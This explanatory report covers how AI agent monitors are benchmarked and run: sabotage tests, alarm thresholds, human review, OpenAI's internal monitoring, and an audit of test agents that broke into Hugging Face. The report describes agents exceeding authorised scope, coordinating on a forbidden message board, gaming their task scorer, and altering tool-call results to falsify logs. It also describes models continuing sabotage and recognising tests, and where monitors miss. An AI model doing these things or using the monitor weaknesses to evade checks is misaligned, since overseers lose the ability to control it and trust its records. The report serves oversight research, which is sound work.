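The most obvious objection to SHADE-Arena is that its agents are following orders. Anthropic replied in 2025 that the benchmark was meant to measure whether models can carry out sabotage, and that other research examines whether they would be inclined to. A motive could later come from a backdoor, a prompt injection or goals that the model acquired accidentally in training. This is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of agents, but it is less convincing for a monitor's recall, which may differ for sabotage that nobody ordered. The benchmark could overestimate that recall, because an agent with a hidden instruction may repeat it in its reasoning and give itself away. It could also underestimate it, because the agent is explicitly told to avoid suspicion, which an agent acting on its own might not try to do.

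Researchers can get closer to spontaneous misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 safety research to do without any instruction to sabotage it, and Anthropic reports that the model never did. In a second test, the institute started agents partway through a record in which they were already compromising the research, to see whether they would continue. Opus 5 actively continued in two of 1,482 cases, and Claude Mythos 5 in 13.6%. Runs in which a model sabotages the research could be useful for testing monitors, but well-behaved models produce very few of them.

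Models may also recognise that they are in a test. When the institute asked models to tell its test runs from real use, Opus 5 chose correctly in 95% of pairs and Opus 4.7 in 72%. This was partly because the test tasks were more obviously high-stakes than ordinary work. Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs, which the institute attributes mainly to more realistic test environments.

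A model may suspect that a setting isn't real without saying so. Anthropic used a tool to translate the internal activity of an early version of Opus 5 into short descriptions while the model audited expenses. One description read "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the instructions nor the model's output mentioned a grader.

This objection is more serious for tests of whether an agent is trustworthy than for tests of monitors. If an agent is told to send $5,000 to a stranger and does so, the log records the transfer whether or not the agent thought the money was real. But the agent might try less hard to hide the transfer if it knows it is being tested. A monitor could also recognise a published benchmark if records from it were in the monitor's training data. Anthropic has kept most of the SHADE-Arena tasks private to prevent this contamination.

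The third problem is that recall depends on how hard the chosen cases are. A clumsy agent makes any monitor look good, and researchers can raise or lower the average by changing the mix of tasks. The best monitor in *Back to Basics* caught only 51.8% of especially hard-to-catch bad runs at a 5% false positive rate. But a set with only hard cases may have the opposite bias, since real saboteurs would also be clumsy sometimes. One solution is to report the hard conditions separately. For SHADE-Arena, Anthropic includes a version in which the monitor can't read the reasoning, and treats the result as an upper bound on how often the agent could escape. Reporting recall for each task would also help, because an average hides the few tasks on which a monitor nearly always fails.

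Even a difficult sabotage test leaves out the deviations operators are most likely to see. The incidents in Opus 5's internal use were attempts to finish the user's task, and auto mode missed most of the unauthorised actions that followed from ambiguous requests. An operator needs a separate test set of overeager actions, preferably from its own logs, and a sample of its own harmless runs. Simulated office work is probably tidier than real work, so a monitor that rarely raises false alarms in simulation may raise them much more often in a messy project.

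## Alarm thresholds, human review and incidents

Nearly every run in ordinary use is harmless, whereas a benchmark may contain as many bad runs as harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The monitor catches 50 bad runs and also flags 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, one person working full time would need more than two years to review them.

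The company could use a stricter threshold or have a second monitor recheck the flagged runs. A strict threshold can miss most leaks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe of the agent's internal activity that detects calls that leak information. At a threshold suitable for stopping an agent, the probe flagged 0.1% of the calls in runs where the agent refused to leak anything, but it caught 21% of the leaking calls. For the second monitor, the table uses the rates of auto mode's slower check, which cleared about 95% of the false alarms it reviewed but also one in nine of the overeager actions.

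| Arrangement | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Alarms to review per bad run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 50 | 49,995 | 1,001 |
| The same monitor with a stricter threshold | 21 | 1,000 | 49 |
| The original threshold and a second monitor | 44 | 2,350 | 54 |

The borrowed rates are for single calls and come from different monitors, so the table is only an illustration. In the table, the second monitor finds twice as many bad runs as the stricter threshold, with about the same number of reviews per bad run found. The second monitor would do worse if both monitors made errors on the same runs.

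The second monitor also only has to read the 5% of runs that the first one flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach for classifiers that check a model's outputs for policy violations. Running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive analysis only on flagged cases reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

### Choosing a threshold

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as a problem with a fixed budget for false alarms:

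choose the threshold t with the highest recall(t), provided that false positive rate(t) ≤ α

If the company's reviewers have time for 1,000 false alarms per million runs, α is 0.1%. The company could instead weigh the benefit of each catch against the burden of each false alarm. In the example, one more percentage point of recall means one more bad run caught, while one more point on the false positive rate means 9,999 more false alarms. That trade makes sense only if catching a bad run is worth almost 10,000 reviews. That might be true for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that leaves spare files behind, so the two should have different thresholds.

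A limit on the average can also hide a problem for one group of users. A team that administers servers may get most of the false alarms because its normal work looks dangerous. The paper suggests a separate limit for each group, but it had too few examples to set one for several of its groups.

The operator must also decide whether the limit applies to calls or runs. The rate per call determines the workload if a person reviews each flagged call, but the operator needs the rate per run if an alarm stops the agent. The strict threshold in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* was set per run, and it caught 26% of leaking runs by their first leak. A threshold chosen on the runs used to train the probe did not work on new runs, so an operator should set the threshold on separate runs.

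Some monitors' scores are meant to be probabilities, so 90% of runs that score 90% should be bad. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a toy example to show that even perfectly accurate probabilities don't keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit, because they don't account for how common bad runs are. The probabilities can also become badly wrong when the monitor moves from testing to ordinary use. If half of the test runs are bad, a score of 90% means the evidence is nine times as likely in a bad run as in a harmless one. When only one run in 10,000 is bad, a run with the same evidence has about a 0.09% chance of being bad.

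### How many dangerous commands people stop

A person may review what the monitors flag, but may not catch much. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

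The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers stopped only six, or about one in twenty. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also became less attentive. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since the testers let most of the dangerous commands through even at the start.

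The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't apply to ambiguous requests, on which auto mode did far worse in the test described earlier. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this study, and a monitor can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.

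Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and used the study to justify the new default. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the choice of commands and setting could have exaggerated it. An independent study of people working on their own projects would be more convincing.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

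Many users don't review commands at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

#### Plans get more attention

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures don't measure how well people detect danger, since a user may reject a plan for being clumsy, and most individual requests probably deserve approval. Still, it makes sense that people engage more with a plan, which arrives once and describes the whole task, than with permission requests, which can arrive dozens of times a day and each cover one command.

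An operator with little time for human review would therefore probably do better to have people approve plans and have software check the agent's later actions against those plans. This is still a guess, because Anthropic's study didn't test whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan.

### Too many alarms for the reviewers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when reviewers tire. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity C. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

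reliability at review n = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), once n exceeds C

With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% with the highest risk scores let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

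Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers give some evidence that attention falls, but they also suggest that the model greatly overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform.

Reviewers may also disagree about which alarms are real. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree less than these simulated ones, but an operator should still write down what counts as a confirmed alarm.

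A stricter threshold reduces the number of alarms, but those that remain may be the hardest to judge. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found this in face recognition. At the strictest setting, which allows about one false match in 100,000 comparisons, reviewers were less than half as likely to spot a false match as at lower settings, presumably because the remaining false matches paired very similar faces. The harmless runs that a strict agent monitor still flags may similarly look a lot like bad ones, so reviewers would need more time for each.

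Software can help by ranking alarms for human review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) does this for possible false alarms, leaving the monitor's decisions in force until a person checks them. Reviewers still need to know the subject. In Srikumar and Nguyen's banking example, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's treatment of a new client was defensible or discriminatory.

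### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use, partly because those agents can read the code behind its safeguards and may try to change it (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, sees the entire conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. It finishes reviewing a session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

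By March 2026, the system had run for five months and monitored tens of millions of runs. It had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing it. That is about seven a day, which a small team can review properly. No real conversation had reached the highest level, which is meant for things like coherent scheming.

This number could be low because the agents rarely misbehave, the threshold is high, or the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs wouldn't solve this. If reviewers read 3,000 such runs and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged runs were bad, but among 20 million runs that would still allow for almost 20,000 bad ones.

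OpenAI does have some other evidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, although employees probably report the more obvious ones. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that the test is easier than real use in several ways. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic is not monitored, mostly from custom or local set-ups. With tens of millions of runs, that could still include thousands.

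Google DeepMind (2026) tracks three measures for monitoring its agents: coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall and response time. OpenAI's coverage is almost complete and its review is fairly quick, but its recall on real work is unknown. Google DeepMind also tried a prototype monitor on a million coding tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, the monitor found overzealous agents but no malice, which is similar to what OpenAI found.

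### Auditing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated on a message board that they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI invited two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they audited the agents' logs.

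The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

#### Checking whether the logs were complete

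The investigators began with about 285 runs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the tool calls that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their source. OpenAI later traced six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore in runs the investigators didn't have.

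OpenAI then searched for any agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 runs, some of which the investigators already had. With about 1,300 runs in total, the investigators repeated the test. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact call and six more to an agent, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that their runs included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't establish that by itself, since the true figure could be slightly below 95%. The test is still a good one for any auditor who has a second record to compare with the log, though it can't detect agents that never posted a message.

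The logs also lacked times for individual actions, which made it hard to put events from different runs in order. The investigators estimated when each action happened from the points where an agent saw the time, for example in a website's response, and assumed that the actions in between were evenly spaced. They checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The investigators estimate that resets of the agents' computing environments erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. In at least 96 runs, about 7% of the total, agents altered the results of tool calls so that the log no longer showed what had happened. The alterations the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out others that were harder to notice. A general search for deception missed these cases, and the investigators found them only when they later searched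 specifically for tampering.

#### What the agents' reasoning added

The actions showed that agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the reasoning traces helped explain why. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their tasks, and 89 expressed interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

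The reasoning also showed that some agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An auditor who saw only its actions might have thought the agent had misunderstood the task. In three to six runs, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. An action log could have shown that no agent alerted a human, but not that some had considered it. The investigators also looked for signs that agents were manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, which makes the traces somewhat more trustworthy.

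#### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the runs were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of runs. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent gave a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

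GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, as about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though nobody could have read so much in six days. The counts of the agents' motives come from this kind of analysis, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

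#### What stayed uncertain

The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented them from testing how the model would act if a detail of the situation changed.

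According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. A company that shuts down a model after an incident could keep a secured copy for investigators to run under supervision.

### Responding to an alarm

A false alarm does little damage if it blocks one call but much more if it ends a long run, so the mildest response should usually come first.

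One response is to block the single action if the agent couldn't easily undo it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action, and the agent could still complete the task with a narrower role. Blocks should disrupt work as little as possible because they are fairly common. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one.

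If the user's instructions don't settle whether an action is allowed, the software should ask the user. The question should state what the action would affect and how it departs from the plan. For example, "The plan covers only auth.ts. May the agent also delete three test files?" gives the user enough information to decide. A request that shows only the command encourages users to approve it out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

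The software should pause the run if the agent keeps attempting forbidden actions, if an ongoing assessment shows it moving away from the task, or if nobody is available to answer an important question. It should save the agent's state so the user can resume the work after a false alarm, as OpenAI's monitor for long runs allows. If the agent may have misused a password, the operator should also revoke it. Google DeepMind's plan escalates similarly, from delayed alerts to restrictions on access and finally to shutting the agent down.

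A person then reviews the run. They should first secure a copy of the log and check it for gaps, then compare the action with the user's instructions, the version of the plan in force at the time and the results the agent had received. They also need to find the likely cause. In one of the cases OpenAI reviewed, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction before complying. The monitor correctly flagged this, but the developer's instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Tarre reports that rewriting the instructions made such incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

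If the monitor made the mistake, the operator should correct the monitor and add the case to the monitor's tests. The operator then has to remeasure recall and false positives on other cases, because a change that removes one false alarm may also let bad actions through. Real failures are also useful tests for the agent. OpenAI built evaluations from failures it observed and found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use.

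*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends writing down how many false alarms and misses the operator will tolerate, and adjusting thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. Switching to a new agent model is one such change, because the new model may write different plans, use different commands and reveal less in its reasoning. A threshold set on the old model's runs may then no longer keep false alarms within the operator's limit.
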